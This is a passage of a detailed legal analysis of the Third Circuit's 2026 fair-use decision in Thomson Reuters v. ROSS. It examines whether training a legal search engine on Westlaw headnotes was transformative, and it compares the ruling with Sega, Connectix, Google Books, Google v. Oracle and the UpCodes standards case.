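If ROSS's purpose was to teach a model which passages answer a question, it was fairly different from the purpose of a headnote, which is to tell a lawyer what a case decided and lead her to the right paragraph. ROSS used its copy of a headnote as one of thousands of examples to train a program, not to inform lawyers, and the program could then handle questions about negligence or tax. On this view, the profit motive counts for less, and ROSS has at least a respectable claim to the first factor. Bibas took roughly this view in 2023, when he thought a jury might find for ROSS.

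Suppose the purpose was to help lawyers find law. A lawyer whose client signed a lease without reading it searches Westlaw, clicks on a headnote, and reads a judge's remarks about a man who never read his agreement. Or she types her question into ROSS and reads the same remarks. The Westlaw editor's work helped her find the passage both times, through a link in Westlaw and through ROSS's training. On that view, the two purposes are very close, and because ROSS charged for its service, it needed some other justification for the copying.

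Both descriptions are true, and there are others. ROSS copied the headnotes to convert text into numbers, which no legal publisher does for its readers. It also copied them to make money from legal information, as any law textbook publisher does. A court has to choose a level of generality between these last two, because under the first nearly every use of a computer would have a new purpose, and under the second nearly every legal business would have the same one.

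The panel described ROSS's purpose as helping people find law because the undisputed evidence showed that ROSS trained the program for its platform. This is a sensible description, since a company trains a search engine so that people can search with it. If the technical step counted as the purpose, a firm that scanned a rival's directory to compile its own could claim that its purpose was merely scanning.

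The narrow description also helps ROSS less than it first appears to, because ROSS taught its program much the same thing that the links teach a human reader. An editor's link shows the reader which passage supports a legal point. ROSS used many of the same links, through the passages graded "great", to show its program which passage answers a legal question.

The narrow description also doesn't explain why ROSS needed these headnotes. Davies told the panel that ROSS could have used "any 0.08%" of them, meaning that it had not taken the heart of Westlaw. But unlike a parodist, who needs a particular song, ROSS could not point to any headnote that its program needed.

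The panel's description is weak because it fits almost any competitor. If two companies sell products that do the same job, one can always say that whatever went into the second product had the purpose of the first. Accolade and Sega both sold games for the same console, yet the Ninth Circuit found that Accolade's copying was fair. Similarity of purpose alone could not have distinguished that case from ROSS's, though the panel also distinguished it by what Accolade needed to copy.

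### Westlaw's own AI

Thomson Reuters had itself used headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw, according to Montgomery-Reeves's statement of the facts. That might have defeated ROSS even under the narrow description of its purpose, because teaching a machine to search no longer looks like a new purpose if the owner of the headnotes also uses them that way.

Montgomery-Reeves raised WestSearch Plus at the argument. Davies answered that it used headnotes only to reach other headnotes, which was "not a method of finding opinions". He said that the only evidence of AI at Westlaw concerned a 2011 algorithm that nobody had updated since, whereas ROSS used deep neural networks. Cendali replied that ROSS was a latecomer, because Thomson Reuters had been training on its own headnotes four years before ROSS existed and Lexis, another legal research service, had an AI product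 in 2010.

The panel does not seem to have relied on WestSearch Plus when it compared the purposes. Neither Brinsa nor TechSpot mentions it when describing the first-factor reasoning, which concerns what headnotes do for people doing research. That was a safer basis for the comparison because nobody disputed that headnotes help lawyers find cases, while the parties had disputed whether Thomson Reuters uses them to improve its search tool.

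Leaving out WestSearch Plus also broadens the reasoning, because the comparison would have had the same result if Thomson Reuters had never trained an AI system.

### "Minimally transformative at best"

ROSS's opening brief called the use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025), and Davies told the panel that other trial courts had used the same adverb. Bibas had found no transformation. The panel's "minimally transformative at best" is much closer to his finding, but not identical to it.

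Comparing ROSS's use with two hypothetical ones makes the reason for the difference easier to see. In the first, a rival website posts Westlaw's headnotes above the opinions, just as Westlaw does. In the second, a university uses the bulk memos to train a program that measures how clearly judges write.

| Use of the headnotes | Is the purpose new if it is "teach a model"? | Is the purpose new if it is "help lawyers find law"? |
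|---|---|---|
| A rival website posts them | There is no model to teach | No |
| ROSS trains a rival search engine | Yes | No |
| A university trains a program to measure clarity | Yes | The description no longer fits |

The panel placed ROSS between the university and the rival website, but much closer to the website. It gave ROSS a little credit for the intermediate step of training, then weighed the use mainly by the service that the training was meant to improve. A court that looked only at the training would group ROSS with the university, which is not after Westlaw's customers. ROSS would be grouped with the website if the court looked only at the finished service, even though ROSS never gave lawyers headnotes to read.

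Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the training step "arguably" made a slight difference, and used "at best" to set an upper limit. The panel held only that ROSS's use was no more than slightly transformative, even if ROSS was right about the training step. Courts often reason this way at summary judgment, where they have to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that is about to lose.

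It made no difference to ROSS whether its use was "minimally" transformative or "not" transformative. Such a slight difference in purpose could not outweigh the profit motive, and the panel accepted no other justification. According to Brinsa, by the time the panel reached the third factor, it was reasoning as though ROSS had no transformative purpose at all.

Grading transformativeness on a scale changes a court's method. The court has to say how far apart the two purposes are, and it can only do that by looking at what the copier built. That makes a grade harder to misread than "not transformative," which can sound like a verdict on a type of activity. A hurried reader might take Bibas to have said that training an AI system never changes the purpose of a work.

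### An ordinary copyright case

Davies opened the argument by warning that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". In rebuttal he said that ROSS's technology was fundamentally the same as the technology behind ChatGPT. Montgomery-Reeves asked whether ROSS could write a brief or advise a client, as ChatGPT can, and Davies agreed that it could not.

She addressed his framing on the first page of her opinion, writing that on ROSS's account the case "appears to concern the future of AI legal technology", but that appearances can deceive. The court had to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use was fair, the usual questions in such a dispute. She cited *Whelan v. Jaslow*, a 1986 Third Circuit decision about dental laboratory software, to support applying established copyright principles to new technology.

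The judges had already taken this approach in June. Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training* reported that they passed over futuristic hypotheticals and asked what courts have long asked about new technologies: what the company copied, why, and whether its product served a different purpose or competed with the original. Cendali said that a company "can't just say AI" and expect to win, and Davies, the opposing lawyer, replied that this was one place where he agreed with her.

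In World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* (2026), the journalist Sarah Speight disputed that label, arguing that the ruling gives plaintiffs and judges a framing of fair use that they may reuse in other disputes. Both views can be right, since a court can apply a familiar test in a case that other courts will study closely.

Whether the case is "ordinary" depends on how ROSS's purpose is described. Companies have copied from rivals to compete with them for as long as copyright has existed, so the case looks familiar if ROSS was using a competitor's headnotes to help lawyers find law, but new if it was teaching a machine which passages answer a question. The panel could call the case ordinary because it had chosen the first description, so that label can't also be a reason for choosing it.

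## Why did it not save ROSS that users never saw the headnotes?

No customer read a Westlaw headnote on ROSS's platform. Neither side disputed this, and it was probably ROSS's best fact. A publisher can easily say what it has lost when a rival prints its text, but that is much harder when the rival's computers process the text in private. The panel still counted this fact only slightly in ROSS's favour.

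### The argument for private copying

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts, ideas or methods expressed. Under this rule, ROSS argued, copyright protected neither what its program learned from the headnotes nor what its customers received.

Training on a question made from the invented headnote about the unread contract would make the network slightly better at connecting "puts his name to a bargain" with signing a contract. That connection is a fact about how judges use English, which the Westlaw editor did not create and cannot own. A customer who later asked about an unread lease would get the judge's words, which anyone may copy. No query could bring up the editor's sentence, because the engine returned only passages from opinions.

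This is known as non-expressive use, which is copying to extract facts, patterns or function from a work without conveying its expression to anyone. ROSS had argued along these lines since 2023, according to *AI Training and Copyright Infringement* by the law firm Weintraub. The argument has some support, because the finished engine could handle questions that no memo had raised, so it must have learned something more general than what particular headnotes said about particular cases.

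A comparison with human learning makes the argument more appealing, but US copyright law restricts copying, not reading. A trainee lawyer might read thousands of headnotes, learn how courts talk about contracts, and find cases faster for the rest of her career, perhaps while working for a competitor of Westlaw. She would owe Thomson Reuters nothing for what she learned, because she only read the headnotes, whereas ROSS's computers learned from copies of them.

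### A private copy is still a copy

Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, told the panel that intermediate copying is not lawful in itself, according to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026). Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives owners several separate rights, including one to reproduce a work and another to distribute copies of it. If a copy counted only once it reached the public, the right to reproduce would add little to the right to distribute. Cendali pointed the judges to a brief by copyright professors on this. (Professors filed briefs on both sides, as the list kept by ChatGPT Is Eating the World records.)

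She also cited against ROSS one of the precedents it relied on most, *Sega v. Accolade*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit said that intermediate copying of code may infringe "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes". The court first held that the copier needed a defence, then ruled in its favour because the copying was fair use.

Cendali was right about the law, but her point establishes only that ROSS needed a fair-use defense for its private copies. How much weight a court should give their privacy in judging that defense depends on why earlier copiers won, and hiding the copies was rarely the main reason.

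### How earlier copiers won

Accolade made video games and wanted to sell them for Sega's Genesis console. It considered a licence, but Sega's terms would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of Accolade's games. So Accolade's engineers bought a console and three Sega cartridges. The cartridges held object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, which the engineers decompiled into a form they could read. They compared the programs to find out what a game needed to run on the console, wrote those requirements up in a manual, and used the manual to make Accolade's games compatible.

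The Ninth Circuit held in 1992 that Accolade's copying was fair use. The rules a game must follow to work with a console are functional, so copyright does not protect them, but Accolade could not discover them without copying the code that contained them. Forbidding the copying would have given Sega control over unprotected rules merely because it had stored them in an unreadable form. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, though the court noted that a player might easily buy both.

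*Sony v. Connectix* came eight years later and involved much more direct competition. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh without buying Sony's console. To build it, Connectix engineers extracted the BIOS, the console's built-in operating software, from a PlayStation and copied it repeatedly while they worked out how it behaved and wrote their own version. The finished program contained none of Sony's code.

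Sony objected that Connectix could have made fewer copies by using a different engineering method, but the Ninth Circuit was unwilling to supervise engineers that closely. It found that Connectix had to copy the BIOS to reach the BIOS's unprotected functions. It called the Virtual Game Station "modestly transformative" because it let people play games on a new kind of machine, and accepted that Sony might lose some sales to a legitimate competitor.

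The companies in both cases copied software, but *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) was about school essays. iParadigms ran Turnitin, a service that checks student papers for plagiarism. Schools required students to submit their work through it, and Turnitin archived whole papers to compare later submissions with them. Four high-school students sued. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the archive was fair use even though iParadigms ran it for profit and had not altered the papers. Nobody would use the archive in place of reading a student's essay, and iParadigms employees did not read the papers. The court described the use as "completely unrelated to expressive content".

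Google copied far more to build Google Books. Libraries gave it more than 20 million books to scan, and it made the text searchable. Users could see which books contained a phrase and how often, along with snippets of about an eighth of a page around the results. Pierre Leval, by then an appellate judge, wrote the Second Circuit's 2015 opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google*. He found the search tool highly transformative because it gave people information about books, which was a different purpose from letting them read the books. The snippets showed users some of the authors' expression, but Google had limited them so tightly that they could not substitute for a book.

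*Google v. Oracle* (2021) fits poorly with the other cases because the copied material stayed in the product. To build its Android system for smartphones, Google copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Java, a programming platform that then belonged to Sun Microsystems. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and then sued Google. A line of declaring code names a task and points the computer to the instructions for it. Google wrote most of those instructions itself but kept the names so that programmers who knew Java could use that knowledge on Android. The Supreme Court held that this was fair use, and thought that Android did not replace Java, which people mostly used on desktops and laptops. The Court also cited *Connectix* with approval, which may be why ROSS and some commentators treated the case as one about intermediate copying.

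| Case | What the copier took | Was copying needed to reach something unprotected? | What the product did | Did it compete with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) | Code from game cartridges | Yes, people could not read the code | Ran as games on Sega's console | Yes, with Sega's games |
| *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) | The PlayStation's built-in software | Yes, for the same reason | Played PlayStation games on a computer | Yes, with Sony's console |
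| *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) | Whole student papers | Yes, to detect matching passages | Warned teachers of possible plagiarism | No |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Whole books | Yes, to locate words in them | Searched books and showed snippets | Not significantly |
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | 11,500 lines of declaring code | No, but programmers already knew those lines | Ran smartphones | No, in the Court's view |
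| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) | Thousands of headnotes | No | Answered legal questions with passages from opinions | Yes, with Westlaw |

Of the six copiers, only ROSS competed with the original without needing to copy it. Accolade and Connectix, the two that competed most directly with the original, had to copy to get at something unprotected. Google had no such need when it copied Oracle's code, but its product did not compete with Java.

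Copiers have won fair use cases whether or not users saw the copied material. Google's users saw snippets of books, and Android contained lines of Oracle's code, yet Google won both cases. In *Sega* and *Connectix*, the final product contained little or nothing of the original, which helped the copiers, but they still had to explain why they had made the copies. Keeping the copied material from users had never been enough by itself in those earlier cases, and it was not enough for ROSS.

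### What the panel said about the intermediate step

TechSpot quotes the two sentences in which the panel addressed the fact that users never saw the headnotes. The panel called the training "an intermediate step" that arguably made ROSS's use slightly different from Westlaw's, but said the training served ROSS's research platform.

The panel judged the training largely by the product it was a step toward, a search engine for lawyers. On that approach, the form the headnotes took along the way doesn't matter much. ROSS might have turned them into questions, numbers or weights in a network, but it made all these changes to build the search engine.

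The panel then had to explain why other intermediate copiers had won. Brinsa reports that ROSS relied on *Authors Guild v. Google* and on a line of software cases running from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle*. *Connectix* belongs to that line, but Brinsa mentions neither it nor *iParadigms*.

The panel distinguished Google Books by purpose. Google had built a tool for searching books, a different purpose from reading them, and the tool could lead readers to buy the books it found. ROSS's engine sent nobody to Westlaw, and ROSS admitted that the engine was meant to replace Westlaw.

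The trial judge had observed that ROSS, like Westlaw, found opinions in response to queries. The panel used that observation to distinguish the precedent, which filled the gap Matthew Sag had found in the 2025 ruling.

The panel distinguished the software cases because those companies had to copy to reach unprotected functional elements and make programs work together. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but it used headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the panel wrote, as quoted by Brinsa.

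### Searching novels and searching an index

Davies's description of headnotes as an index makes the comparison with Google Books worse for ROSS.

People read novels for the story, the characters and the prose, so Google gave books a new purpose when it turned them into a search tool that could find every novel containing the word "lighthouse." ROSS used parts of one search tool to build another. That was not a new purpose, because an index already exists to help people find things.

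*iParadigms* has the same limitation as a precedent for ROSS. Students write essays to show what they know, and Turnitin used the essays to catch copying. A closer parallel to ROSS would be a company that trained a rival plagiarism checker on thousands of Turnitin's reports, which mark suspicious passages. Teachers would see the rival's results but never Turnitin's reports. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning would give that company little help, because it would be using the reports for the same purpose as Turnitin.

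The difference also affects how much it should matter that users never saw the headnotes. An author normally loses a sale only if somebody can read the copy instead of the book, so a copy that nobody can read does her little harm. Cendali similarly said that visibility mattered in Google Books because the court was asking whether people would read snippets in place of whole books, and that it was not relevant to a platform built on Westlaw. A lawyer can benefit from a headnote she never sees if a search engine has used it to lead her to the right passage, so ROSS's engine could give customers part of the benefit of the headnotes without showing them any.

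This reasoning has a limit, because the engine did not contain an index like Westlaw's, with an entry for each point of law. It had learned from several thousand entries how questions relate to answers, and it applied what it learned to the other opinions in its database. It is hard to say how much of its quality came from the editors' choices and how much from the opinions and the training method. The panel did not need an exact answer, since it was comparing purposes, but the weaker the connection between the headnotes and the finished engine, the stranger it is to describe the engine as serving the headnotes' purpose.

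### Why Connectix won and ROSS lost

*Connectix* is the hardest precedent to reconcile with the panel's decision. Sony's BIOS made PlayStation games run, and Connectix copied it to make a program that did the same thing. If a court asks only about the ultimate purpose of the copying, as the panel did with ROSS, Sony's and Connectix's purposes look at least as close as those of Westlaw and ROSS. Connectix and ROSS both hoped that customers would choose their product over the original, and neither included the copied material in what it sold.

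Connectix arguably offered a new platform, because people could play their console games on a computer, even in places without a console. ROSS could make a similar argument about letting users ask questions in plain English. A different machine is perhaps a bigger change than a different way of asking, but the difference doesn't seem large enough to explain the opposite results.

Another possible explanation is that code is functional. The trial judge relied partly on this in 2025, and it has some force, because courts give code thinner protection than prose, and headnotes are prose written by people for people to read.

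Judge Bove tested that contrast by asking Cendali to compare headnotes with the declaring code in *Google v. Oracle*. He suggested that declaring code "shoots the programmer" to the right part of a program. Clicking a headnote takes the user to the part of an opinion that she wants, and that part is public. Both are short pieces of text used mainly to direct people to other material.

It's a good comparison, and Cendali did not really deny the likeness. She answered that the Supreme Court had regarded declaring code as barely protectable, and that its decision depended on letting programmers use their existing skills on a new platform. ROSS's customers, by contrast, did not need Westlaw's wording to use ROSS. They also never saw it, which helped ROSS elsewhere but hurt it here, because people have to see a familiar system of labels to benefit from it.

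Function alone can't distinguish *Connectix* from ROSS, because headnotes have a function too, and courts have excused the copying of purely expressive works, as in Google Books. The nature of code matters mainly because the engineers in *Connectix* could not read object code, so they had to copy it to learn the unprotected part.

Bove made this point to Davies on rebuttal. He said that the copiers in the Ninth Circuit cases had "ones and zeros that had to be reverse-engineered" and could not have reached the information without the intermediate use. ROSS's employees, by contrast, could read the opinions in English. Davies replied that the opinions "are not the work", meaning that Thomson Reuters was suing over headnotes and that the court should not ask whether ROSS could have read something else.

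Davies's reply has some logic to it. In *Sega*, the unprotected information was inside the work that Accolade copied, so the court asked whether Accolade could get it out any other way. Asking the same about headnotes still hurts ROSS's case, because the unprotected part of a headnote is the legal point, and anyone who can read the headnote can learn that point and restate it. The same point is also in the opinion, which further weakens the need to copy.

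If ROSS instead wanted patterns in legal language, as it said, those patterns were in ten million opinions as well as in the headnotes. ROSS might have had a better argument if Westlaw's editors were the only people whose writing could teach the program what it needed to know. But Davies had told the panel that any 0.08 per cent of the headnotes would have worked.

Necessity is therefore the best explanation of why *Connectix* came out differently. The explanation is imperfect because the Ninth Circuit let Connectix choose a convenient method that involved extra copies. But Connectix had to copy the BIOS at least once whatever method it chose, so convenience affected only the number of copies. ROSS, by contrast, copied the headnotes because it was convenient, not because it had to.

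### Could ROSS have written the questions without the headnotes?

*Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model...*, a preview of the decision by the law firm Stevens & Lee, lists among Thomson Reuters's arguments that ROSS could have built its product from the opinions it already held. Davies had conceded at oral argument that ROSS could have written its questions from those opinions, and Cendali said that ROSS's own experts had admitted this.

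The method would have been ordinary. A drafter would open the opinion about the unread agreement, find the judge's remark that a man "takes it as he finds it", and write, "Can someone get out of a contract by saying he never read it?" She would then put the judge's passage in the memo with the grade "great". Because she would start with a complete answer, she wouldn't need Westlaw's link to find one. She would still have to find weaker and irrelevant passages for the other grades, but headnotes weren't essential for that either.

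Working from the opinions instead of the headnotes would have taken more time. Suppose a drafter needs 20 minutes longer to find a point of law in an opinion than to adapt a headnote. That adds about 8,300 hours over 25,000 memos, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. For the 2,243 headnotes in the judgment, it adds about 750 hours, or less than five months. The 20 minutes is a guess, but it suggests a serious expense for a start-up. More drafters or more money could have solved that problem, whereas Accolade's engineers could not have read ones and zeros by eye however much money they had.

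Davies's main answer was that fair use does not strictly require necessity, and that a copier needs only a legitimate purpose. He quoted *Sega*, where the Ninth Circuit spoke of a person who "has a legitimate reason" for seeking to understand a program. But he left out the sentence's second condition, "and when no other means of access to the unprotected elements exists". The court required both, so the sentence counts strongly against his claim that a legitimate purpose is enough.

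He was more persuasive in denying that the requirement is strict in every case. The Supreme Court did not ask whether Google could have done without Java's declaring code, and Android could probably have worked with new names that programmers would have had to learn. In *Warhol*, the Court said that copying may be justified when it is "reasonably necessary to achieve the user's new purpose", which is looser than requiring that the user have no alternative. A parodist, too, could usually have chosen another song, but she still has a reason for using the one she chose.

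Even a looser standard would not have saved ROSS. Google copied Java's names in particular because millions of programmers knew them. ROSS's reason applied to any competently written set of legal questions, and it chose Westlaw's because someone had already done the work. The panel's contrast between necessity and ease sounds harsh, since most copying is done partly to save effort, but ROSS had little other justification.

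### The direct purpose and the ultimate purpose

The panel distinguished the software cases without rejecting them, but it described purpose differently from the Ninth Circuit. In *Sega*, the court acknowledged that Accolade's "ultimate purpose" was to sell games for the Genesis, but gave more weight to the "direct purpose" of the copying, which was to study what the console required. In *Connectix*, the court likewise treated the commercial use as indirect because the copying happened at an intermediate stage.

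ROSS could have done well under that approach. Its direct purpose was to find out which passages answer which questions, and it sold subscriptions later. The panel gave that direct purpose only a little weight.

*Warhol* gives the panel some support, because the Supreme Court put more weight than many earlier courts had on whether a commercial use shares the original's purpose. The Ninth Circuit decided its cases long before *Warhol*, and they do not bind the Third Circuit anyway. But *Warhol* concerned a picture that magazine readers could see, so the direct and ultimate purposes of printing it were hardly different. The Court did not say which of the two purposes courts should use when a copier studies a work in private and then sells something else.

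A company that reverse-engineered a games console in Philadelphia today would probably still win, because it would need to copy the code and the panel accepted such a need as a justification. But it would have a harder time persuading a court there that its use was transformative. It would have to rely mostly on necessity, and the fact that no player ever saw the copied code would help only a little.

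## Why did ROSS lose when UpCodes had won five months earlier?

ROSS also had a Third Circuit precedent that was newer than the software cases. On 7 April 2026, while ROSS's appeal was pending, the court ruled that a start-up called UpCodes was probably making fair use of copyrighted technical standards that it published in full on its website. A Third Circuit panel has to follow the court's earlier published decisions, so the judges in ROSS's case had to apply that ruling or find a relevant difference between the cases.

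ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument for June 11 in 1st appeal*, whose author had joined a brief supporting ROSS, said of the UpCodes ruling that ROSS "could not have asked for a better fair use precedent". Robertson (2026) was more cautious in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, warning that the ruling might be hard to apply to AI. On 27 April, the Third Circuit's *Text Order* (2026) gave both sides two weeks and seven pages to explain what effect, "if any", the ruling had on the appeal.

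### What UpCodes published

The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) is a non-profit organisation that writes technical standards for industry. Legislatures often make these standards binding by naming them in a law without reprinting their text. For example, the International Building Code, a model code that Philadelphia and other places have adopted as law, says that steel pipe piles must meet the material requirements in ASTM A252. A builder has to find A252 to learn what those requirements are.

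UpCodes runs a searchable online library of building codes. In April 2024 it began publishing ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium without a licence. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and ASTM appealed.

In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, Restrepo (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that UpCodes's use was transformative. ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, but UpCodes published them to tell people what the law requires. He inferred this from how the site worked. Users had to choose a jurisdiction before reading a standard, and the site then showed the version in force there, with any local amendments. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the building code adopted them. UpCodes kept showing the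 old versions because those were still the law, so the site would have been a poor source for an engineer looking for the latest practice.

ASTM objected that UpCodes had not changed a word. Restrepo answered that a use can be transformative in purpose even if the text stays the same. He followed *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found it fair for a non-profit to post 184 standards that were part of the law.

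UpCodes also had a good reason to copy these particular works, since it could not tell people what the law was without copying them. The court accepted this reason even for notes and appendices that were not binding. For example, A252 lets the wall of a pile be up to 12.5 per cent thinner than its nominal thickness, so a nominal 10 mm wall must measure at least 8.75 mm. A table in the appendix helps readers find the minimum for different thicknesses. Restrepo thought it reasonable to copy the table along with the rule, because people would use it to work out what the rule required.

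The court was less generous to UpCodes on commercial use than the trial judge, who had called the use "largely noncommercial". UpCodes is a for-profit company that sells subscriptions with bookmarking, annotation and AI tools, but anyone who opened an account could read the standards for free. Restrepo accepted that the free standards probably brought UpCodes some business, though the evidence did not show how much. He concluded that the commercial nature of the use helped neither side much and did not outweigh the transformative purpose.

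UpCodes had only defeated ASTM's request for a preliminary injunction, after the two sides had exchanged limited evidence. To get the injunction, ASTM had to show a reasonable probability of eventually winning. The court held that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair-use defence, but it did not finally decide the question.

### What ROSS made of the ruling

In its *Supplemental Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (2026), ROSS Intelligence asked the court to reverse summarily. It argued that if UpCodes, a for-profit start-up, could show whole copyrighted works to the public, ROSS had an even better case because it showed the public none. It described both companies as having built research platforms from copyrighted "standards". But a headnote isn't a standard in the sense that mattered in *UpCodes*, because nobody has to obey it.

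ROSS also distinguished between what a copier does and what it intends. Restrepo had said that the first factor calls for an objective inquiry into the use. ROSS argued that Bibas had instead looked at its motive when he found that ROSS took the headnotes to make a competing tool easier to develop. Objectively, ROSS said, it had taught a model how legal words relate to one another. That was true, but it was also an objective fact that ROSS had sold the resulting engine to lawyers as an alternative to Westlaw. Restrepo had looked at what UpCodes offered its users, and applying the same approach to ROSS means considering the engine as well as the training.

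The brief also argued that ROSS's use was more transformative than republishing a work unaltered because it "involved a change in medium". The *UpCodes* opinion undercuts this argument. It discusses *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, in which another appeals court held that turning printed books into free digital copies was not transformative, because people used both versions for the same purpose, reading.

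ROSS had a stronger argument when it quoted Restrepo's statement that "some overlap in audience or general aim" does not necessarily defeat fair use. ASTM and UpCodes both served builders and engineers who wanted to comply with building rules. The court could have treated that shared aim as a shared purpose, but it looked for a more specific purpose and found a difference. ROSS could fairly ask the court to examine the purpose of its training just as closely.

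The two sides disagreed about whether ROSS had offered anything for free. ROSS pointed to a free Chrome extension, a two-week trial and some users who had free access to the whole platform. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS had no free option. ROSS also argued that its paying customers, like UpCodes's, were paying for technology and not for the copied works.

The supplemental brief did not use a passage in the *UpCodes* opinion that might have helped ROSS more. Restrepo wrote that an indirect commercial advantage from copying weighs less than direct profit, citing *Sony v. Connectix* among other cases. Like Connectix, ROSS never sold what it had copied. The comparison with UpCodes is still imperfect, because UpCodes gave the copied material away and charged for extra features, while ROSS charged for the search engine that the copied material had helped to train.

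### Thomson Reuters's answer

Thomson Reuters' *Appellee's Briefing Regarding American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), filed the same day, argued that the decision changed nothing and that its reasoning supported ruling against ROSS. UpCodes had copied the law, while ROSS had copied private editors' analysis of it. That analysis had no legal force, since an editor at Lexis might summarise the same opinion differently. ROSS also didn't need the headnotes to give people access to the law, because the opinions were free and ROSS already had them.

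This was a good answer to ROSS's use of the passages about explanatory material. ROSS told the court that *UpCodes* had placed explanatory, non-binding legal materials at the edge of copyright protection. But the *UpCodes* opinion says that the ten standards moved further towards the edge once they became part of the law. It discusses explanatory notes separately, under the third factor, and allows UpCodes to copy the notes inside those standards. The table in A252 belonged to a document that the building code had adopted as a whole, while no legislature had adopted Westlaw's headnotes.

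Both readings of *UpCodes* were plausible to some extent. As the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi wrote in LawNext's *Each side claims the same recent ruling supports its position* (2026), the court had relied heavily on the specific purpose of disseminating the law, and it was unclear whether its reasoning extended to training AI on editorial content.

At the argument in June, Davies began with *UpCodes* and asked again for summary reversal. Restrepo, who had written that opinion and now sat on ROSS's panel, interrupted within a few sentences to ask about market harm. Davies later returned to the case, arguing that the change from index to training was "such a dramatic difference" that it had to be transformative under *UpCodes*. Cendali cited *UpCodes* for the rule that the party claiming fair use has to prove it.

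### The two cases side by side

The panel affirmed in September, so it did not accept that *UpCodes* required reversal. Justia's summary of the ruling in *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) does not mention *UpCodes*, but the grounds it lists are nearly the opposite of those on which UpCodes won. According to the summary, ROSS's use was highly commercial and minimally transformative, involved substantial copying, and harmed the value of Thomson Reuters's work and its potential markets.

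| | UpCodes | ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the copied text | Part of the law in places that adopted the building code | An editor's summary, with no legal force |
| Owner's purpose | Tell industry about best practice | Help researchers find and understand the law |
| Copier's purpose | Tell people what the law requires | Train an engine that helps researchers find the law |
| Did the public see the copy? | Yes, in full and for free | No |
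| Did the copier need that text? | Yes | No |
| Evidence of lost customers | Some ASTM subscribers had viewed the copies, but nothing showed that any had cancelled | Some law firms had switched from Westlaw |
| Who had to prove fair use? | UpCodes | ROSS |
| Stage of the case | Preliminary injunction, after limited discovery | Summary judgment, after discovery |

The burden of proof does not explain the different results, because Restrepo put the burden of showing fair use on UpCodes, even at that early stage. Before the panel ruled in *ROSS*, the law firm Sterne Kessler had attributed the *UpCodes* result to ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market.

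The firm's point has some merit, though, because the gaps in the evidence hurt ASTM. It earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling standards, but the court could not tell how much of that came from standards that were part of the law. Sales of the individual standards had also dropped after ASTM updated them, which suggested that few people wanted to buy the old versions. Restrepo therefore called the fourth factor equivocal. UpCodes still won because the other three factors favoured it. An equivocal fourth factor would not have been enough for ROSS, which had already lost the first factor and, before the panel, the third.

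At the argument in ROSS's case, Bove agreed that somebody has to supply evidence once the court has identified the relevant market. But he thought identifying the market was a question of law, so he doubted that either side had a burden at that stage.

The early stage of *UpCodes* matters more, because the finding about purpose might not last. ASTM also sells a subscription package of more than 2,300 standards mentioned in building codes. Restrepo wrote that the court did not know whether the package contained the versions that were law or arranged them under the codes that adopted them. If it did both, ASTM would be selling something very similar to what UpCodes gives away, and the two purposes would be harder to separate. Still, the stage can't be the whole explanation, because the court in Washington reached a similar result in *Public.Resource.Org* at summary judgment, on a fuller record.

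### Why could UpCodes publish what ROSS could not even hide?

It seems strange that UpCodes could put whole copyrighted works on the internet while ROSS could not use short summaries in private. If copyright is mainly meant to stop people from getting a work without paying for it, the results look backwards.

But publication hurt UpCodes's case under the fourth factor, because someone who can read A252 for free has less reason to buy it, and Restrepo accepted that this is the kind of harm that counts. UpCodes overcame the problem because its purpose required publication. The public could not have learned what the law was from a private copy of A252, and a builder who relied on a paraphrase might have broken the law.

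Hiding the headnotes kept anyone from reading ROSS's copies for free, but it did not supply a purpose that required them.

This is clearer if we change who sees the copies in each case. If UpCodes had kept ASTM's newest standards on a private server, trained a program on them and sold engineers advice about best practice, no customer would see a standard. But UpCodes would be using ASTM's work for the same purpose as ASTM, and its case would look much like ROSS's. If a city copied the invented headnote about unread contracts into its ordinances, a website that told residents what the ordinances required would have a strong claim to publish that headnote word for word, regardless of what Westlaw charged for it.

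### Can both decisions be right?

The two decisions are consistent if a court judges a copy by what it ultimately does for the product's users, and then asks whether that required the owner's text. UpCodes told people what the law was, which ASTM was not trying to do, and it needed the exact words to do so. ROSS helped lawyers find cases, as Westlaw does, and could have written its own questions.

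The first half of that principle is harder to apply than it sounds, because the court described purpose more narrowly for UpCodes than for ROSS. Under the broad description that counted against ROSS, ASTM and UpCodes might have shared the purpose of helping builders follow the rules. ROSS's purpose might have been to teach a machine how legal language works if the court had described it as narrowly as the purpose that helped UpCodes win.

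The outcomes can reasonably differ because UpCodes's narrower purpose changed what its users received. A builder in Philadelphia who bought ASTM's current standard could get a newer text than the one the city enforced, whereas UpCodes showed the enforceable one. ROSS's narrower purpose mainly changed how the company built its product, and its users still got passages that a headnote could have led them to.

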